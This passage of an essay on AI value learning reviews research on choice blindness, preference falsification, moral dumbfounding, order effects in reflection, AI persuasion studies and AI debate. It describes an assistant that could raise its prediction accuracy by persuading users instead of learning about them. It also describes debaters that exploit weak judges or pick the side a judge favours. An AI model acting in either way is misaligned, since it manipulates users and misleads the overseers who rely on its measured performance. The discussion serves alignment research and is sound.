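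Researchers disagree about how often people miss the swap in choice blindness experiments. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice it and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed the wrong photograph in eight of thirty trials. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had widened at the wrong photographs, a sign of surprise, whether or not they reported the swap.

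In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, 23 other people could identify only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. So the estimate of how often people notice a swap without saying so depends heavily on how memorable the pictures are, and some of the correct answers may have come from hindsight. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to studies that use conjuring tricks, although they see no strong reason why people would not also keep quiet there. In the study of moral opinions, increasingly pointed questions afterwards uncovered only about 4% more of the reversals.

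If people noticed the swaps without saying so, their self-knowledge would not be in doubt, but we still could not assume that the reasons they gave stated their values. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never reported a swap, eight admitted to giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Most of the ten thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Someone who misses a swap is at least sincere, whereas these people knowingly justified choices that were not theirs because the situation seemed to call for it.

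People also reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less competent, in three experiments by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). Users might therefore object less often when an assistant with a reputation for being clever misremembers what they told it. Careful interviewing seems to help people notice swaps. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues guided participants through the moment of their choice before asking about it, and the participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without guidance.

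People's opinions can also shift towards answers falsely attributed to them. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people rated political proposals on a tablet that secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to explain them. A week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result. A system that asks people to justify opinions it has wrongly attributed to them could thus move them towards those opinions.

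The effect has limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), a large Argentine study, found no change in voting intentions, though an earlier experiment in Sweden had found one. Participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they did not notice the alteration. A learner could therefore ask people how sure they are and give little weight to their reasons for views they hold weakly.

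### Speaking without cost or before an audience

Grassi's participants lost nothing by defending the wrong photograph, and people rarely lose anything by citing an admirable reason. Economists have measured how this affects stated preferences by asking some people what they *would* pay for something, such as the protection of a forest, and asking others to actually pay. The amount by which stated payments exceed real ones is called *hypothetical bias*. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 such studies in 2005 and found that stated amounts were on average 2.6 times the real ones. A few extreme results accounted for much of that average, and the median ratio was 1.35. If Anna says she would pay 135 euros extra for green electricity, a reasonable first guess is that she would really pay about 100.

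An earlier review by John List and Craig Gallet found that people exaggerate more about public goods, such as clean air, than about things they buy for themselves. A learner that took such answers literally would tend to overestimate how public-spirited people are. Dividing every answer by 1.35 would not fix this, because the ranking of what people value would stay the same. Anna need not be lying when she exaggerates. She may care about the climate but forget, while the question is hypothetical, that she also has a roof to repair. Her answer would then be decent evidence that she holds the value, but poor evidence of how much she would give up for it.

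Reasons are probably at least as vulnerable to this as sums of money. Anna can just as easily say that she bought the panels for the climate as that she bought them because of the neighbours, and the first reason sounds better. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that make a good impression *social desirability bias*. In the early 1990s, about 40% of Americans told pollsters that they had been to church in the past week, while the sociologist Kirk Hadaway and his colleagues estimated from counts of attendance that the true figure was about half that.

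False answers are still informative. A person who falsely claims to have been in church may think she ought to have gone, which would be evidence about her values, or she may think the interviewer expects it, which would be evidence about her audience. People tend to admit more embarrassing behaviour to a computer form than to a human interviewer, so they may answer a machine more frankly. That advantage could shrink if the machine converses like a person and seems to have opinions of its own.

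When people are punished for expressing certain opinions, whole societies can misstate what they want. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, each person weighs the relief of speaking honestly against the penalty for doing so, which falls as more people speak. Suppose ten people all privately dislike their government. The first will protest whatever the others do, the second will protest if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. If the first person were slightly more timid and also waited for one other, nobody would protest, and the government would look popular although nobody's opinion of it had changed. Kuran uses this mechanism to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

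Asking for reasons would not have exposed the falsehood, because people who profess an opinion they don't hold also have to give reasons that fit it. Kuran adds that they keep quiet about the facts and arguments that support their real view, so other people never hear those arguments and may in time be unable to think of them. A secret ballot could still reveal what such people want even though a record of their public arguments could not.

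An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows how much privacy matters when people state their values. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) privately surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh and found that 87% thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most of the men underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told half of them the true figure, then offered everyone a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the uninformed men, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of the informed men. Before the men learned the true figure, an observer would have misjudged their values from their public statements or their behaviour, and their private answers were better evidence.

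### Judgements without reasons

Some people hold on to a moral judgement after they have run out of reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding* in a study from 2000 that they never formally published. They interviewed about thirty American students about a story in which an adult brother and sister secretly sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how the researchers also invited students to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls.

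An interviewer challenged every reason the students gave. If they mentioned the risk of birth defects, he pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. The share of students who thought the siblings' behaviour was acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. If so, a learner that recorded "risk of birth defects" as a student's reason would wrongly predict that contraception would change her mind.

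Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had good reasons, which the interviewer had talked them out of stating. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 25 for the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

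They then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, most of the 21 withdrew reasons they had given, and 13 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Two others had chosen that statement before he insisted. Yet even afterwards, none of the 21 believed the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

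A third study followed 53 students over several weeks to find any who really had no reasons for their judgement. Only fourteen believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it causes harm. Four of the fourteen had disapproved anyway. In interviews, one said he or she had meant only that society disapproves, two revised their answers, and the fourth saw the inconsistency but kept to his judgement, which made him the only clear case of dumbfounding among the 53 students.

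Other researchers continue to find more dumbfounding. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, object that this way of screening people excludes many who really are dumbfounded. They tested a group in China, a group in India and a third group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and counted people as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". About half of the Chinese and Indian participants who judged four scenarios chose it at least once. Dumbfounding also occurred outside taboo subjects. In India it was most common, at 26%, for a dilemma about pushing one man off a bridge to save five. The figures may be somewhat high, because people who chose that answer did not have to type out a reason.

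Royzman and colleagues probably have the better explanation of the original interviews. Their students kept their beliefs but changed what they were willing to say, under mild pressure from a polite interviewer. This is a problem for learning values through argument, because a system that argued with its users and recorded which reasons they still defended would have recorded that these students had none. The form of the question also matters. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people asked to justify their judgement of a harmless but offensive act were more often lost for words than people asked to justify their judgement of the person who did it. Somebody who can't say what is wrong with an act may still be able to say what it shows about the person who did it.

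### When deeds and reasons disagree

Moral philosophers ought to be good at giving reasons. In a survey of professors in five American states, published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields, and these differences were not statistically significant.

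These figures are for groups, so in principle every ethicist who had eaten meat could have been among the 40% who did not condemn it. But as a group, ethicists condemned eating meat about three times as often as professors outside philosophy did, and ate it nearly as often. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on most issues. Vegetarianism was the exception, since the ethicists there both held stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it.

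Suppose an ethicist condemns meat but eats it twice a week. He may be weak-willed, like Ruth with her cigarettes, in which case his values are the ones he states, despite what he eats. Schwitzgebel has suggested instead that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than good by their own standards. On that account, the ethicist sincerely believes that eating meat is bad but has no particular plan to stop. We can tell these cases apart by checking whether he has tried to change. Ruth signed a contract that would cost her 500 euros if she smoked. If the ethicist has never even tried a vegetarian restaurant, an assistant that filled his fridge with vegetarian food would be enforcing an opinion he has not adopted as an aim.

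Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, has the opposite problem. He is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that a slave is property, and his conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to give Jim up, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't do it and says the man is white. Afterwards he concludes that he is too weak to do right, not that slavery is wrong, and that he may as well do whatever comes handiest.

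If a system had asked Huck for his reasons, he would have sincerely said that stealing is wrong, that Jim belongs to someone, and that decent people return what belongs to others. A system that then helped him act on these principles would have sent Jim back into slavery.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who made the case famous in 1974, reads it as a conflict between bad morality and good feeling. All of Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim, and only sympathy for his friend holds him back. Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). After weeks on the raft, Huck has seen that Jim hopes, worries and misses his children as anyone would. She thinks Huck is moved by the fact that Jim is a person, which is an excellent reason not to betray him, even though Huck could not state it as a reason. Arpaly's reading is more interesting for value learning because it implies that Huck's behaviour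 reveals something he cares about that he would not have mentioned even in an honest interview.

The case is also a problem for the idea that a person's values are what they think worth pursuing after considering the matter. Huck considers at length and reaches the wrong answer. An observer might say that Huck has not considered enough, and would have sided with Jim if he had ever heard a good argument against slavery. That may be true, but the observer would be relying on his own view of slavery, not on anything Huck has said.

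Huck's case does not show that conduct is generally more trustworthy than stated reasons. A man who grew up among bigots may sincerely reject what they taught him and still cross the street to avoid his immigrant neighbours, so his reasons are better than his conduct. We would misjudge him if we always trusted conduct, and Huck if we always trusted reasons. Most readers judge both correctly because they already know whether the reasons or the conduct is decent in each case.

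### Values that resist words

Like Huck, many people lack the words for what they care about most, and having to explain themselves can lead them away from what they like. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler think that people who have to give reasons focus on whatever is easy to describe, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their ratings to match.

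The groups were small, and students who disagreed with experts about jam were not necessarily wrong. A later experiment by Wilson and others measured students' own satisfaction instead. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Jam and posters are matters of taste, and people may be better at describing what they value than what they enjoy. Still, the same thing could easily happen when people decide where to live, because it is much easier to talk about the rent than about what makes a street feel like home.

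Anna's elderly father has sat with a sick friend every Thursday for six years. If someone asks him why, he says "you just do". He would think it odd to need a reason, but he isn't dumbfounded by the question. A philosopher might call this loyalty, though he has never used the word about himself. A system that learned his values only from the reasons he gives would learn almost nothing about one of the most important things in his life.

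When a system serves several people, those who explain themselves well gain an advantage over the others, even if the system treats everyone's interests equally. Suppose Anna and her father are going on holiday together. She prefers a city by 1 point and he prefers the sea by 2, so that each gains that much from the holiday they want and loses as much from the other. The sea would be better for the two of them taken together, with a total of $2 - 1 = 1$. The assistant knows how strongly each of them cares but has to infer who wants what. Anna has explained herself at length, and it is 90% sure that she wants the city. Her father has mumbled something about liking the water, and it is 60% sure that he wants the sea. It therefore expects a city holiday to be worth

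$$(0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 1) + (0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 2) = 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$$

and a seaside one to be worth $-0.4$, so it books the city. It has not favoured Anna on purpose. Its uncertainty about her father has shrunk his stake from 2 points to 0.4, and the same thing will happen next year unless it finds some other way to learn what he wants.

One remedy is to help people find the words, as GPT-4 did with nearly everyone it interviewed for the values cards. But an interviewer can also suggest a value the person never held, and the experiments with altered questionnaires suggest that many people would accept it and even argue for it. The risk may be greatest for those who most need the help, since Strandberg and colleagues found that participants with weaker analytical skills corrected fewer of the false answers. If an assistant told Anna's father that he visits his friend out of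 religious duty, he might well agree, and the assistant could start reminding him about church.

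## Whether argument uncovers values or changes them

If Anna's father agreed that he visits his friend out of religious duty, a defender of argument-based value learning would say that the assistant stopped too early. It should have challenged that explanation, for example by asking whether he would still go if he lost his faith, and recorded only what he still endorsed afterwards. This reply relies on the third premise of the case for learning from reasons, that a value someone still endorses after hearing criticism is closer to what she really values than a choice she never examined. The premise is plausible if criticism mainly removes mistakes. But criticism can also change what people care about, and then what they endorse at the end depends partly on the conversation.

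### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the basic method in 1955, applying it to rules of reasoning. People amend a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the method to moral judgements and principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and called the state in which the two agree *reflective equilibrium*.

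Suppose Anna believes that adult children should look after their parents, but also that a friend who broke off contact with a violent father did nothing wrong. She can condemn her friend or narrow her principle. She decides that people owe care to parents who cared for them, tries this on other cases, and keeps adjusting her beliefs until none of them gives her a reason to revise another. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) explains that in *wide* reflective equilibrium, her beliefs must also fit relevant scientific and philosophical background theories. She might have to consider what psychologists know about the effects of violence on children.

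Alignment researchers usually mean a more demanding version, the answer someone would give with unlimited time and knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky's related proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), is for an AI system to act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as an extension of reflective equilibrium and notes that neither idea is very precisely defined.

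Anna could start on Rawls's method this evening, but nobody has ever been in the idealised position, so a system can only treat a real conversation as a small step towards it. That makes sense if further argument would keep bringing her closer to the same values, whatever values she started with and whichever arguments she heard first.

### The same three arguments in two orders

Anna still has to decide between the job abroad and staying near her father. Her assistant puts three arguments to her, and we can give each a weight:

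- *Need*: nobody else would notice if her father stopped eating. This counts 3 points for staying.
- *Career*: she has wanted work like this for twenty years and may never get another offer. This counts 2 points for going.
- *His wishes*: her father would hate to be the reason she turned it down. This also counts 2 points for going.

Like many people, Anna is harder on arguments against the view she already leans towards. She gives them half their weight and all other arguments full weight. In the table, positive totals favour staying.

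| Order in which she hears them | After the first | After the second | After the third | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need, career, his wishes | +3 | +2 | +1 | Stay |
| Career, his wishes, need | −2 | −4 | −2.5 | Go |

In both cases she has heard everything and sincerely endorses a view that has survived the arguments against it. Of the six possible orders, she stays in the two that begin with her father's need and goes in the other four. An assistant that recorded only her final view would reach opposite conclusions about whether she puts family before work, depending on the order.

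Anna is arguably making a mistake, because an argument doesn't get weaker by coming late. If she gave all three arguments their full weight, the total would be $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$ in any order, and she would go. But her decision would still depend on which arguments the assistant chose. If it had never mentioned her father's wishes, the total would be $+1$, and she would stay. The idealised version avoids this by including every argument, which no real conversation can do.

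Order can also matter when nobody makes a mistake. When Anna's principle about parents conflicted with her judgement about her friend, she narrowed the principle. If she had already used the principle to settle several hard cases and been satisfied with the results, she might reasonably have kept it and decided that her friend was wrong. Her beliefs would be consistent either way. Goodman's method requires her to restore agreement, but it doesn't determine which belief to revise.

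In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported a test in which the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgements about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities, although professional philosophers should be less vulnerable than Anna to such effects. In one dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path. In another, they can save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. People who see the pushing case first tend to judge the switch more harshly. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is a difficulty for a method that adjusts principles to fit cases.

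In a 2015 follow-up study, the same researchers made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the order effects, which were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion. These were short questionnaires about invented cases, and a philosopher who spent a year on the question might well do better. But an assistant would also rely on short conversations, mostly with people who have less practice than philosophers.

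### Whether reflection has anything to uncover

Economists who correct people's choices for mistakes usually assume that good reasoning would leave one consistent set of preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued against this in 2016. A man in a cafeteria might take whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he may feel more like cake when he sees it first. That feeling isn't an error in his reasoning, so correcting his errors won't reveal which he "really" prefers.

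This is convincing for cake, but some corrections are still useful. Anna's false belief about her thermostat is a mistake on any account, and correcting it brings her choices closer to what she wants.

Psychologists have argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The other gave a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2. Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. A learner would therefore infer opposite rankings from their choices and their prices. Reflection might persuade a student to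 make the two answers agree, but it is hard to see why either would be the one she had held all along.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply this research to AI. They conclude that asking people for their preferences affects how those preferences form, so no system can simply record preferences that already exist. They want designers to regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that any changes are coherent, based on accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation, and endorsed by the person on reflection. The last condition raises the original difficulty again, because a conversation that changes what someone wants can also change what she endorses.

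Kanwal and Tran's review also suggests that the problem is less serious for some values than for others. They distinguish passing wants from goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and report that abstract values are relatively persistent. They also cite evidence that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Anna was concerned for her father before the assistant asked about it, but she may work out how much of her career she would give up for him only while answering.

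### When the assistant supplies the arguments

An assistant that learns people's values by arguing with them usually chooses the arguments too, and AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British policies. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a scale from 0 to 100, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the view they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

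In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

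Hackenburg's team measured opinions about policies, which depend on both facts and values. Someone who changes her mind about a tax after hearing 37 claims about its effects may have the same values as before. Her new opinion probably expresses those values better than her old one if the claims were true, and worse if they were false. A value learner that interprets the change in her opinion as a change in her values would be wrong in both cases.

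A second experiment suggests that the danger depends heavily on the kind of conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's earlier opinion of a universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their opinion.

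Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of 1,500 dollars a month by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a fuller measure of people's attitudes showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, measured immediately afterwards. One reason for the difference is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, because the subject rarely came up, though users who encountered it often were no more persuaded than those who encountered it rarely. The covert remarks were also brief, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

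Velez and colleagues reasonably take this as good news about secret manipulation. It is less reassuring for argument-based value learning, which depends on long conversations about the values it is meant to infer. A fifteen-minute conversation in which an assistant asks Anna to defend her view of her duties to her father is much more like the open conversation than the passing remark.

Such an assistant would not have instructions to persuade her, which should make a large difference. However, even a mild slant can change attitudes. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, everyone had to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave some people a balanced account of the advantages and disadvantages of social media, and others a more positive one. The positive version made attitudes more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that difference remained three weeks later.

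### Learning people's views by changing them

The same system may supply the arguments and record the verdict, which can reward it for persuading users instead of learning about them. Suppose that 60 of an assistant's 100 users favour some policy and 40 oppose it, and that its developers reward it for predicting what each user will say at the end of a conversation. If it predicts "in favour" for everyone, it is right about 60 of them. If it first argues for the policy and converts opponents at the 48% rate that Hackenburg's team found, about 19 of the 40 change their minds, and the same prediction is right about 79 users. Its measured accuracy rises by 19 percentage points without it learning anything about the users. Social media companies face a similar problem when their feeds shape the preferences they then measure.

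Developers could remove the most obvious part of this incentive by having one system conduct the conversation and rewarding another for predicting the user's answer, though the conversation would still partly shape that answer. They could also ask the same question of a comparison group who had not talked to the assistant, to measure how much it changes people's answers on average.

It is also unclear how much "surviving criticism" means when the critic is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and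 the replies persuaded them more. A learner that counts an unanswered objection as a concession would therefore record concessions from users who just saw no point in answering.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, found exploratory evidence in its conversations that people with more extreme views could become entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. If so, a view might survive criticism because the criticism hardened it, which is a reason not to treat survival as a simple measure of how deeply someone holds a value.

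Asking people again later is a better check. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A system that had stored people's opinions right after the conversations would by then have been acting on many they no longer held. The later opinions were not necessarily wiser, since people may have forgotten good arguments as well as bad ones. But an assistant that will act on someone's values for years should at least ask about them more than once.

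### Ways to argue without steering

In the inquiry dialogues that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose, the assistant is not trying to persuade. A standard list of critical questions would also give it less freedom to choose convenient ones, but it would still have to ask them in some order. A neutral interviewer that happened to ask first about her father's need would lead Anna to stay as surely as a partisan one.

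Assistants could also tell people when they are trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people, some of whom saw the chatbot's instructions before the conversation, including the position it would argue for. Disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. This helps when there is an intention to disclose, but an assistant can slant a conversation without being instructed to.

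*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests recording a new value only if it is a demonstrable improvement on an earlier one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might discover that she cares about respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each should come first. If she can say what her old value overlooked, she and others can check that explanation later. But she still judges what counts as an improvement, and a persuasive assistant could influence that judgement too.

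Debate between two opposed AI systems is the most ambitious of these safeguards. In Anna's case, the debater arguing that she should go would mention her father's wishes if the other side left them out. Anna would judge the debaters' arguments and would no longer have to defend a view herself.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a reason to think that people are better at this. They argue that reasoning evolved for argument between people, and that we are lazy and biased when we produce reasons for our own views but fairly demanding when we assess someone else's. Mercier and three colleagues tested this in 2016 with the trick used in choice blindness experiments. Participants solved reasoning problems, gave their arguments, and later assessed what they took to be other people's arguments, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't recognise it, more than half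 rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer.

Those problems had right answers that anyone could work out from the information given. The participants in Hackenburg's study were also judging someone else's arguments, but they were poor at spotting false claims, presumably because they couldn't check them. Mercier and Sperber's theory is therefore most encouraging for debates where the judge already has what she needs to assess the arguments.

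### How well people judge AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 human judgements on obscure scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two AI systems, and picked again. About half of the judges had started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, the share stayed at around 50%. This supports the idea that it helps to have a second AI argue the other side. But random guessing would give 50%, so judges were only moderately better than chance after a debate.

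Groups did better. When the researchers combined several judges' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is useful for questions of fact, but it doesn't transfer easily to one person's values, because a jury voting on whether Anna should put her father first would mostly be expressing its own values.

Style can also mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

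Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may not be due to order, because there were only four stories and each had a fixed speaking order. The two figures therefore come from different stories, some of which may have been harder. Liu and colleagues also found that judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations. Judges of a dispute about what Anna owes her father would have no comparable evidence to use.

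All of these questions had an answer key. So did those in an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged debates about COVID-19. When Carro and colleagues reviewed previous work on debate, they listed only one study of subjective questions, their own *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). That study used 145 moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, but the judge was another AI model. So none of these experiments shows whether debate helps people judge questions of value.

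The study with the AI judge suggests two problems to look for. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. When a debater could choose its side after reading a description of the judge, it tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favour, even if it had consistently taken the other side when asked beforehand. If Anna's assistant let debaters choose their sides this way, she might hear mostly what she already thought, so the assistant would have to assign one debater to the opposite view.

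*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes that there is a threshold of judge ability above which debate helps judges and below which it misleads them. Judges above the threshold recognise a sound correction when they see one, so debaters do best by being honest. With weaker judges, debaters do best by exploiting the judges' weaknesses, and further training makes the debaters better at this. A majority vote has a similar threshold. If three judges err independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

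The paper calls the threshold an intuition, and warns that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many. Carro's 2026 results suggest that people can be above it on some factual questions, at least when debaters haven't trained to exploit them. Nobody knows whether people can be above it on questions about values. Researchers could use factual questions to select good judges and hope that the skill carries over, but someone good at spotting a false claim about aircraft may be no better than anyone else at noticing that an argument has persuaded her through her guilt about her father.

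### Views that survive in any order

Even without knowing people's true values, researchers could test whether people reach the same verdict when they hear the arguments in a different order, and whether they stand by it months later. An assistant could use the same tests and act only on views that pass. Anna's decision to take the job would fail, because two of the six possible orders would lead her to stay. In all six, she cares about her father, her work and her father's wishes. The assistant could rely on that and treat how she weighs them as unsettled.

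Anna can hear each argument for the first time only once, so after she has considered her father's need first, the assistant can't find out what she would have thought if it had begun with her career. It could present the arguments in different orders to different users and learn how much order matters for that kind of question, but that wouldn't show what Anna would have decided. It could also simulate her hearing the arguments in every order, but the simulation would have to be accurate about how she weighs family against work, which is what the assistant was trying to learn.

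A stable view can also be a bad one. Huckleberry Finn believed he ought to return Jim to his owner, and he would have believed it whatever order he had heard the arguments in, because none of the arguments he had heard was against slavery. This kind of test removes views that depend on how a conversation happened to go, but it can't supply an argument that nobody has made.

For views that fail the test, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that a system look for actions that are reasonable whatever the answer turns out to be, or delay acting while people think further. Anna's assistant could ask the employer for another month and find out what a daily visit from a carer would cost.

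## Using behaviour and reasons together

If Anna gets another month to decide about the job, her assistant will see more of what she does and hear more of what she says. The two overlap, because giving a reason is itself an act. When Anna says "I can't leave my father", she has chosen those words over others and over silence. She may have chosen them to inform the assistant, to look like a good daughter, or to end the conversation.

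### Speech as behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to stated reasons, since what a person would say is part of what she would do. Suppose Ruth smokes and says she wants to stop for her children's sake. The absurd explanations still fit both her smoking and what she says. For example, she could be perfectly rational, and her only desires could be to smoke exactly when she does and to say exactly what she says.

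Counting the possibilities gives the same result. Suppose Ruth values either smoking or not smoking, and an observer records whether she smokes and whether she says she wants to stop. There are four possible combinations of what she does and what she says. A planner assigns one combination to each of the two values, so there are 16 possible planners and 32 pairs of planner and value. Eight pairs fit what the observer records. Ruth values smoking in four of them and not smoking in the other four, so an observer who started by treating all the pairs as equally likely still gives each value a probability of 50%.

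A more realistic explanation of the same form is that Ruth values smoking and also wants people to think she is a good mother. Asking her whether she was sincere won't rule this out, because her answer is more behaviour to explain.

### Trusting what people say on reflection

Defenders of reasons can accept all this, because they already make the normative assumption that someone who sincerely justifies a choice after thinking about it values what she cites. People rely on this assumption with each other all the time. It also looks better than noisy rationality in Ruth's case, since we know her errors are not random.

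*Normative assumptions*, an online essay that builds on the theorem, considers a broad version of the idea, in which a system learns human values from what people say about them. People lie, mislead and have biases. Developers could train the system to discount false statements, but they would need people to label examples as false, and those labels would be human statements too. The essay concludes that this procedure has some use as a definition of human values but probably fails badly in some unusual cases.

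The essay also shows how much people already assume when they call something a mistake. Suppose someone offers more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In a second case, she offers more because the seller has complimented her, and in a third, the exchange is also broadcast to the world. Her behaviour is the same each time, but the essay classes the first case as a bias, the second as somewhere in between, and the third as perfectly rational. These judgements depend on what we think a person could reasonably care about. The essay therefore suggests that designers teach a system to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before letting it interpret their answers.

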